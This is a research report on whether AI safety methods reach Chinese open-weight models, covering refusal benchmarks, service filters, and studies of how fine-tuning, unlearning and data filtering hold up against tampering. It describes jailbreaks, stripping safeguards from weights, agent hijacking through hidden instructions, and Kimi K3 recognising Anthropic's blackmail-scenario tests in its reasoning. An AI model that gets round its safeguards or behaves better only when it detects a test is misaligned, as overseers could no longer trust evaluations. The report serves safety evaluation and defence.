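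Safety classifiers are easier to reuse because they are separate from the model they protect. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of classifiers built on its Qwen models. The general approach has spread to a major Chinese developer, though Alibaba made its own version instead of adopting an American one.

A classifier protects people only if the model's host turns it on. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that anyone with the weights can trivially bypass a classifier, but they still recommend including one because it helps prevent accidental misuse, deters unskilled attackers and gives downstream developers something to build on.

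### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the result with other open and closed models. Refusals will not stop a skilled attacker, so the researchers ignored them and measured how dangerous such a person could make the model.

The altered gpt-oss remained less capable in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In biology, it may have been slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. OpenAI treated these results as a reason to release gpt-oss.

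This kind of test gives a much better idea of the risk from deliberate misuse than a count of refusals does. But it is only as thorough as the people who run it, and an attacker with better data or a later technique might get more out of the same weights. The test does not make the model safer, so it reduces harm only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel a release when the result is bad.

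The method has influenced what Chinese experts recommend. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, and cite OpenAI's study as an example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists such tests as a research priority. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the listed contributors is from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, and an employee's contribution does not commit the employer.

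Neither document identifies a Chinese developer that has run this test on its own model before release. The adoption condition suggests that developers might be slow to start because the test takes computing power and time, does nothing to improve the product, and may produce a result the company would rather not have. A customer or regulator could give them a reason to run it by asking to see the results.

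### What developers report about safety

Moonshot published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2 that compared it with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. The evaluation used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that generates hostile prompts and helps analyse the answers. The test categories included HarmBench and CyberSecEval, a set of hacking tests from Meta. Moonshot thus directly used safety tests published by others, though it did not cite Anthropic's constitution. This fits the argument that publishers gain more influence when they make their work easier to use.

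Moonshot's evaluation was small, with three attack prompts for each combination of subject and attack method, or six where the tool worked in both English and Chinese. Kimi K2 passed every plain test about crime, but only about 58% when an automated attacker kept rewording the request. People reviewed the results, and Moonshot acknowledged that the reviewers' judgements were partly subjective.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026 without a safety evaluation. Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but CAISI noted that it had reported no results for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent.

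A developer may have done safety work even if it published no safety evaluation. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, so Z.ai had very probably trained it to refuse some things. A company may keep its methods secret, run tests for a regulator without publishing them, or decide that readers care more about coding. Chinese rules require companies to carry out a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, so they probably do some testing that they don't publish.

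A downstream developer choosing between GLM-5.2 and another model could not learn from Z.ai how well the refusals worked or what might weaken them. If customers cannot compare models on safety, a developer that does careful work gains little business from it and has less reason to adopt the next safety method.

### Frameworks and commitments

Several Chinese developers have made general promises about safety. Z.ai joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to assess the risks of its most advanced models and to explain publicly which risks it would consider intolerable. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments from China's AI Industry Alliance that cover safety testing and transparency.

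These promises leave the companies a lot of freedom. More than two years after Seoul, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting safeguard results, and DeepSeek's V4 report has no safety section, even though the company signed. Either company may have done more in private. But outsiders can check a commitment to transparency, and so far these two have published little under it.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is far more specific. Five of its eight contributors work for Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the other three work for Z.ai. The framework adapts an earlier one from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which assumed that a developer could watch how people use a model and withdraw access.

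The new framework sorts models into zones, taking into account what people could do with the weights after altering them. A developer may release a green-zone model openly, should widen access to a yellow-zone model in stages or restrict who can download it, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. The authors argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer cannot step in later. They distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and share the result with everyone, so a model that only experts can alter may still become dangerous in the hands of people with no expertise.

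Much of the advice draws on research from Western laboratories and universities. It describes removing hazardous material from pretraining data as one of the most durable defences available, citing three studies, including one by Anthropic. It also warns that filtering does not stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. Other ideas, such as confining dangerous abilities to parts of a model that the developer can withhold, have so far worked only at small scale. *GLM-5* explains that Z.ai already uses classifiers to select useful web pages for its training data, so the company has some of the tools that filtering would require. The framework does not say that Z.ai uses them to exclude dangerous material.

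This is good evidence that foreign safety research has reached people inside a leading open-weight developer, but weaker evidence that the research has changed a model. The framework's recommendations are voluntary, and it lists no companies that have agreed to follow them. It also leaves out loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this more likely.

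The framework's main example from practice is GLM-5.3. Z.ai cited the model's potential for misuse and first let selected security partners evaluate it under controlled conditions. It then broadened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This staged release was a real change from GLM-5.2 and gave defenders some time to prepare. It also came before the framework, which may therefore record a decision Z.ai had already made for its own reasons. Domestic pressure may also have contributed, since China's cybersecurity standards committee has called on open-source developers to disclose risks and specify forbidden uses.

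The framework does not say whether the evaluations of GLM-5.3 included harmful fine-tuning. The next GLM release will better indicate whether Z.ai follows the advice it helped write, particularly if the company publishes a worst-case test with the weights.

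## How released open-weight models behave in independent tests

Open-weight developers publish little about safety, so outside tests are the main evidence of how much safety work has affected their models' weights. These tests measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Testers usually use the model as released, so the results apply much more to ordinary users than to someone who removes the refusals first.

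### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 would help with

CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 without adding any filter, so its results reflect what Z.ai had trained into the model. One test consisted of 30 requests for help with hacking, such as planning an attack, writing malicious code or getting past common defences. Every request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests when CAISI used the most effective jailbreak, which often made the model's answers less detailed.

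GLM-5.2 behaved very differently on ten tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark, where it could send up to 300 messages per task and never refused. Each task supplies a flawed version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asks for the most powerful exploit the model can build. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should not allow. A model that helps write one isn't necessarily misbehaving, because defenders write exploits too, often to prove that a flaw is serious, but an attacker can make the same request in the same words.

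This difference probably explains why another test of GLM-5.2 gave a worse result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the test's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

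On sensitive biology questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often than the US ones. It also gave more detail than the US models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much they would have helped anyone.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. CAISI then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted more of these attacks than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed US models.

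These results fit the adoption condition, because a hijacked agent harms Z.ai's customers, and customers who work in security want a model that will write exploits. But more capable models may simply be better at noticing hidden instructions, and results for one model can't rule that out.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2 and no more restrictive about hacking. The British and American institutes tested it on all 41 ExploitBench tasks for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which first appeared four days before Moonshot published the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The score counts milestones towards arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

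The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way through, so the institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

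Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. A lack of skill held it back, but that gives little lasting protection because the next model may be better. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, mainly those that required working out how a program functions from its compiled code. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the British institute's testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

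### How much depends on the stated purpose

Terrorism is a useful topic for comparing models because nearly every developer would say its model should refuse to help with it. For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the London nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models. It asked each question once, in English, with no jailbreak or follow-up. The models refused outright in 57% of responses, and in another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave a would-be attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds.

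The models complied with 17% of requests when the testers stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the testers presented the same requests as research without changing the technical content. Anyone can claim to be a researcher, so refusals that depend on the stated purpose mostly stop people who are careless or candid about their aims. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern on hacking requests.

Such refusals still have some value, because not everyone who plans violence is careful. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool gave practical help with terrorism or mass violence. Refusals in an ordinary assistant could plausibly have made some of those plots harder, although the count doesn't measure how many attackers would have found another source.

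Protection also varied widely by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Developers have apparently concentrated on the best-known dangers. The pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has identified, so there may be other gaps.

### Refusals by the model and refusals by the service

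Many comparisons between open and closed models don't separate the model from the service around it. CAISI tested the safeguards of the US models with their providers' filters on, and those of GLM-5.2 without any filter. This is a fair comparison of what users encounter if they run GLM-5.2 themselves, but a poor way to find out which developer's training produced better refusals.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, uses 430 tasks built from known software flaws and hacking competitions. Each task includes three separate requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that triggers it, and build a working exploit. Of the 1,290 requests, GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit.

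Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 may have helped defenders, but the model does not refuse to build exploits. The test requests did not state a malicious purpose, so Z.ai may have chosen to allow them.

However, 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from a provider's filter or an automatic switch to another model. Saebo and colleagues stopped each attempt when that happened, so they didn't find out what the closed models would have done on their own.

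In its tests of ability, CAISI used versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the providers' filters disabled but the models' trained refusals intact. They scored 38% and 41% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2, so their refusal training did not prevent them from building exploits. Much of the difference in how closed US models and open Chinese ones handle such requests probably comes from the filters.

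This limits what a closed developer could achieve by publishing its refusal training. Even if Z.ai copied Anthropic's training perfectly, GLM might still build exploits on request, because Anthropic relies on a filter to stop Claude from doing so. Publishing the filter as well would help only where a host chose to run it.

Z.ai might not want such a filter. The five closed models that refused every risky request also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones, counting simple proofs of concept as safe. Claude Opus 5.5 was the strictest. Under the adoption condition, this would be a large loss of capability for any company that sells to security teams. Filters can also act too late. In 12 of the tasks counted as refused, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had already left working attack code in their workspace.

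Open-weight developers use filters on their own services. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights, unfiltered, on another company's servers. On Moonshot's service, the model seemed to refuse 70% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program, but most of these apparent refusals were empty replies from Moonshot's filter. The unfiltered weights refused 4%. For unsafe requests, the refusal rates were 98% on Moonshot's service and 86.5% on the unfiltered weights.

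Agarwal's audit was small, and the model reasoned before answering on Moonshot's service but not elsewhere, so the filter may not account for the whole difference. Even without the filter, the model refused most of the plainly unsafe requests, so Moonshot had trained some safety into it. Agarwal cites one earlier outside audit of a Kimi model, *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues. Such tests are especially useful for Moonshot's models because a buyer who tried Kimi only through the company's service could be badly misled about how the downloaded weights behave.

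### Whether open models are less safe as released

Tech Against Terrorism concluded from its pilot that "open versus closed was not the dividing line" in safety. It ranked Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest models, with China's MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models and two stripped models ranked near the bottom.

That is a reasonable description of models as their developers release them, though the pilot included only four closed models and 23 open-weight ones. The ranking shows that an open-weight model can refuse about as reliably as a good closed one, but not that the two groups are equally safe on average. The distinction also still matters for deliberate misuse, since the stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and nobody can download Claude and strip it in the same way.

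Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in biology in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. They also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse, and gave every model each prompt five times. The table gives results for ten of the 19 models.

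| Model | Weights | Refused clearly harmful requests | Refused requests about harmless proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 100% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 100% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 100% | 91% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 73% | under 1% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | Open | 48% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Closed | 11% | 4% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Closed | 9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 1% | 0% |
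| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | 1% | under 1% |

Both open and closed models appear near the top and near the bottom. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that Asian models refused harmless requests less often than American ones, although they had too few models to detect a moderate difference. The company behind a model mattered much more than its region. Claude's refusals were so uniform that the researchers suspected a filter, and they caution against treating those refusals as a measure of Claude's weights. The same may be true of Kimi K2.6, given what Agarwal found on Moonshot's service.

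The results also show that a developer's citations are a poor guide to how its models behave. DeepSeek and Meta are the best-documented users of Anthropic's safety work among open-weight developers, yet later models from both companies refused only one of 75 clearly harmful requests. A later model from Moonshot, which did not cite constitutional AI for Kimi K2, refused all 75. Anthropic's methods may have worked for other subjects, and DeepSeek and Meta may have changed their training before releasing the later models.

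### Why similar behaviour is weak evidence of influence

If a new Qwen model began to refuse the same requests as Claude, the refusal rate alone would not show why. Alibaba might have copied a method that Anthropic published, trained Qwen on Claude's answers, or trained it on public data that Anthropic had also used. Or Alibaba's staff might have decided independently that a model should not explain how to make a bomb.

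Similar ability is just as ambiguous as evidence of distillation. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that GLM-5.2's skills as an agent rival those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Distillation could produce this similarity, but companies that train large models on much the same code also tend to get similar results.

In the audit, Agarwal tested Kimi K3 on scenarios from Anthropic's published research on "agentic misalignment", which test whether a model will do things like blackmail someone to reach its goal. Agarwal read 100 of the model's reasoning traces by hand. The name of the test appeared in 42 of them, and Anthropic's name appeared in 53. Text about Anthropic's research had therefore almost certainly reached Kimi K3's training data, which is a form of influence. That text may have come from Anthropic's papers, news stories, forum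 posts or Claude's outputs.

Anthropic also would not have wanted this influence. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so publishing a safety test can make the test less informative about the next generation of models.

A government's influence can be just as hard to trace. CAISI found in late 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but 7% when asked in English. This could result from deliberate training to satisfy Chinese regulators or from pretraining on censored Chinese web pages.

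### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Shared weights are the easiest cause to detect. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by its refusal vectors, the patterns of internal activity associated with refusing. The fingerprint survives fine-tuning, compression and merging, and it differs between unrelated model families. An investigator could use it to check whether a supposedly new model is a modified Qwen. The method requires access to both models' internals, so outsiders can't use it to compare an open model with Claude.

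*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether one model derives from another, which can work from the suspect model's text alone. The test relies on the fact that later training examples leave a stronger trace in a model than earlier ones. If the suspect model's text matches examples from the end of a developer's training run better than examples from the start, the model probably derives from that run. The tester must know the order of the training examples, which usually only the original developer does.

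Similarities between models are the best evidence of copying when nobody had a reason to produce them independently. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) looks for habits that the instructions did not require, such as how an agent breaks up a task or recovers from an error. The same idea applies to refusals. It is little evidence of copying if two models both refuse to explain bomb-making, but copying becomes much more likely if they also refuse the same odd, harmless questions in nearly the same words.

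A developer can also plant such a clue by watermarking its model's outputs with a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests whether a model trained on watermarked outputs shows traces of the pattern, and checks the method on models that weren't trained on them. Rewriting the outputs before training, or training the model further afterwards, weakens the evidence.

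Knowing which prompts a model refuses is more useful than knowing how often it refuses. Weidener and colleagues compared models prompt by prompt and found that Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Mini resembled Claude in what made them refuse, although they refused far less often. DeepSeek R1's refusals were negatively correlated with Claude's, which counts against the idea that R1 had picked up Claude's refusal behaviour in this field. But R1 refused so rarely that the correlation is based on very few cases.

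Copied methods are harder to identify because a method may not leave a distinctive trace. A before-and-after comparison helps only if it includes developers who did not use the method. Suppose that adopters' models refuse 40% of harmful requests before publication and 70% a year later, while similar non-adopters' models go from 40% to 60%. The adopters improved by 30 percentage points, but 20 of those points would probably have come anyway, so the best estimate of the method's effect is 10 points. Even that could be too high, because companies that adopt safety methods may already have been planning to do more on safety.

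Simple comparisons between versions can also mislead. On the later *RefusalBench* leaderboard from Applied Scientific Intelligence, MiniMax M3 refused 29% of requests about the most dangerous proteins, up from 14% for M2.7. Its refusals of harmless requests rose by the same 15 points, from 6% to 21%, so the increase is not clear progress. The leaderboard also used a new panel of judges for M3, so part of the change may not be real.

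The clearest answer would come from training four versions of one base model. The first would get the developer's ordinary post-training. The second would add the published method, the third answers from a leading closed model, and the fourth public safety data. Testers would then run all four on the same machines without filters, using new requests that state a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no purpose. Repeating each run would show how much the results vary by chance.

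Z.ai is well placed to do this because it built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model. Outsiders can do it on smaller open models. They would need to try several, because a method can help one model family much more than another, as Chacón Menke and Tan found with self-criticism.

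## Experiments on whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

Fine-tuning, merging and editing all change a model's weights, and any of them can weaken its safeguards. A safety method that Z.ai or Alibaba adopts from Anthropic or OpenAI may therefore stop working once other people modify the released model. Researchers have tested this by tampering with models. Safeguards that change how a model behaves mostly fail quickly, while those that keep it from learning something in the first place last longer, though how much longer varies between experiments.

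### Refusal hides knowledge without removing it

A model learns about viruses, explosives and hacking from its pretraining data, before refusal training starts. Refusal training changes whether the model uses that knowledge but doesn't remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning usually adds only a minimal "wrapper" around abilities the model already has.

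Someone who wants dangerous answers from an open-weight model therefore only has to undo its habit of refusing, not teach it anything about weapons. A modest amount of further training or editing is enough. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed the published attempts and found that even the best safety training and unlearning have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. A step is one small update to the weights, and pretraining takes many thousands of them.

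Stripping a model's safeguards can remove nearly all of its refusals. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests, though two models are too few to show what stripping usually does.

A model that complies with harmful requests after its safeguards are removed isn't necessarily dangerous, because the tampering may also have damaged its abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways, tried many settings for each, and counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Under the most effective modification, every model scored above 0.74. Without the 90% requirement, one Qwen model became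 very compliant, but its knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%.

All 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading open-weight models are many times larger. But size probably offers little protection. In smaller trials, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 70 billion were about as easy to alter as the small Qwen and Llama models.

Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. The 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.35 on their scale after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. A company that adapts GLM-5.2 to legal drafting could therefore unknowingly sell a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the one it downloaded. This affects ordinary users, who never chose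 a model without safeguards. The company could catch the problem by testing refusals again before launch and fix it with some refusal training.

### Attempts to make post-training safeguards last

In one common approach to tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model until the attack works less well. Papers that introduce such defences often report that the defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that even the best ones last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. One reason may be that designers train and test against a narrow range of attacks, while attackers can try others.

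Hossain and colleagues compared defences under the same conditions. They tested five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, and applied seven published defences to each of three models. No defence withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. The best of the five hardened versions lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but scored about 18% on the knowledge test, against 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

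Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After careful tuning, one defence cut the harm score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. It still failed against full-strength malicious fine-tuning. Tamper resistance might therefore protect a company whose fine-tuning data happens to contain a few bad examples, even if it doesn't stop anyone trying to remove the safeguards.

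Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove knowledge from a finished model. A widely used method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes text about the unwanted subject and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested RMU in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They measured success by loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts text.

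Unlearning resisted fine-tuning less than the best filtering method did, but a developer who tested only the finished weights would have chosen unlearning. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model had a much higher loss on medical text than models that had never trained on any. Its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning on medical papers began. At 1.8 billion parameters, it needed one-thirteenth as much fine-tuning as the most resistant filtered model to match an ordinary model.

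The likely explanation is that unlearning, like refusal training, suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights. Restoring it takes much less training than learning it the first time. That gave researchers a reason to look at pretraining instead.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is the most complete test of that idea. O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, removed text about hazardous biology from a pretraining dataset and trained models from scratch on the rest.

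Their filter has two stages. For the first, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A program searches every document in the collection for these terms, which is fast and takes little computation. More than 90% of documents contain too few of the terms to need further checking and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the remaining documents and discards those it classifies as hazardous. They trained it on nearly 200,000 examples, including ordinary biology papers labelled by experts. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

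The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had flagged. That was 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a final part that used more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final part, where it removed about 5%.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice, so that their training was as long as the unfiltered model's. Any large difference between the models should therefore come from the missing documents.

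To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Many of the original questions were too easy to guess (always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%), so they dropped those that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format that kept them from comparing the options. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

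The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous-biology documents that had supplied the filter's key terms, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards did.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, a post-training method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models learned nothing about hazardous biology from the same articles. This gives filtering a large practical advantage for open-weight models, which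 thousands of people may fine-tune for harmless reasons.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

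How much this weakness matters depends on what information is missing. If a model can find a dangerous fact with a search engine, so can its user, and the model adds little. But experts search better than beginners because they know what to look for and which results to trust. Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they know of no direct test on large ones. A model that has never learned virology, for example, might find the right paper but misjudge it.

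### How much work it takes to undo filtering

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens of fine-tuning isn't "a very large amount". Someone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can usually continue for several thousand at little extra cost. The researchers place more hope in the difficulty of finding good training data. They relied on a collection of hazardous-biology documents and test questions that had cost its creators more than $200,000, even though it was designed to be harmless. Collecting dangerous material would probably take more money and rarer expertise.

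Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost under $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable data. They also tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, up to about $80 for the largest, which had 3 billion parameters.

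This is the strongest evidence against relying on filtering, and it fits the argument about data. Maiwald and colleagues removed sequences that came from a public database, so anyone could download them again. Instructions and practical know-how for making a weapon are harder to find in one place. Filtering should therefore last longest where the missing knowledge is rare, and do little where a good replacement dataset is publicly available. It also hinders individuals more than a well-funded laboratory.

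Results also depend on how researchers measure recovery. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models still resisted relearning after hundreds of millions of tokens. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that a filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The results probably differ partly because a model can learn the style and vocabulary of medical writing long before it learns enough medicine to answer questions. The two studies also filtered out different subjects and used models of different sizes, so neither figure is a general measure of how durable filtering is.

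Glarou and Jaggi made filtering more durable by adding suppression. Every 50 steps during pretraining on the filtered collection, they took one training step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed, so that the model became worse at predicting them. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. Unlearning after pretraining raised the number needed only from 100,000 to 150,000.

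The advantage grew with model size, from about three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. If it kept growing, suppression could matter a great deal for large models, but nobody has tried it on one. Two million tokens is still a small amount of text, so an attacker might not find the work hard despite the large relative improvement.

Rathi and Radford also improved filtering, by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A history of a city may contain two sentences about an epidemic, and their method hides those sentences and keeps the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computing to reach the same loss on medical text. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The largest models trained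 with the new method scored close to chance on two medical exams but lost only a little ability in biology, the most closely related field.

Rathi and Radford found that a model could still learn to refuse questions about a subject their method had filtered out of its training data, though some researchers had worried that not knowing the subject would prevent this. After the same refusal training, their filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and didn't start refusing ordinary ones. Removing whole documents worked less well, because that model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore combine Rathi and Radford's kind of filtering with refusal training, and the model would still lack the filtered knowledge if someone later removed the refusals.

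### GRAM: knowledge in parts that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps. A developer that also wants a full version, for example for vaccine researchers, would have to pay for pretraining twice. In July 2026, the US company AE Studio and Anthropic published a way round this called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe how it works:

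1. Before training, the developer adds small groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of the network. Each sensitive field, such as virology, gets its own module.
2. The developer labels the training data as general text or as text from one of the sensitive fields.
3. When the model trains on general text, its general-purpose weights learn in the usual way. Now and then the developer also switches on a random module, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.
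4. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the general weights and the virology module to predict the next token. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only part of the time.
5. After training, the developer deletes the modules for any fields it wants to withhold.

Step 4 concentrates most of the virology knowledge in the module. If every virology text updated the general weights, the knowledge would spread through the whole network and deleting the module would remove little of it. If no virology text updated them, the separation would be cleaner, but the full model might be worse at virology. In the main experiment, about half of the sensitive text updated the general weights.

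Before an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules and publish the rest. Roland and colleagues mention this use briefly, because they are mainly interested in giving different customers of a closed model different abilities. The deletion has to come before release, because any user can switch back on a module that is merely switched off in the published file.

To compare models of different sizes, Roland and colleagues use a measure called the compute ratio. They look up how much training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss on a given subject, and divide it by the ordinary model's full training:

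compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to match the loss ÷ its full training.

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and a GRAM model with its virology module deleted predicts virology text only as well as the ordinary model did after 4,000 steps. The ratio is then 0.4. Developers want a ratio near 1 for everything they keep and a low ratio for what they remove. The ratio rarely gets close to zero, because a model can predict much of a virology paper from the patterns of ordinary English alone.

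In the most realistic test, a model with 800 million parameters was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting the module for a field removed the model's knowledge of that field about as thoroughly as filtering it out of the training data, and general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions of the model that GRAM produced with one.

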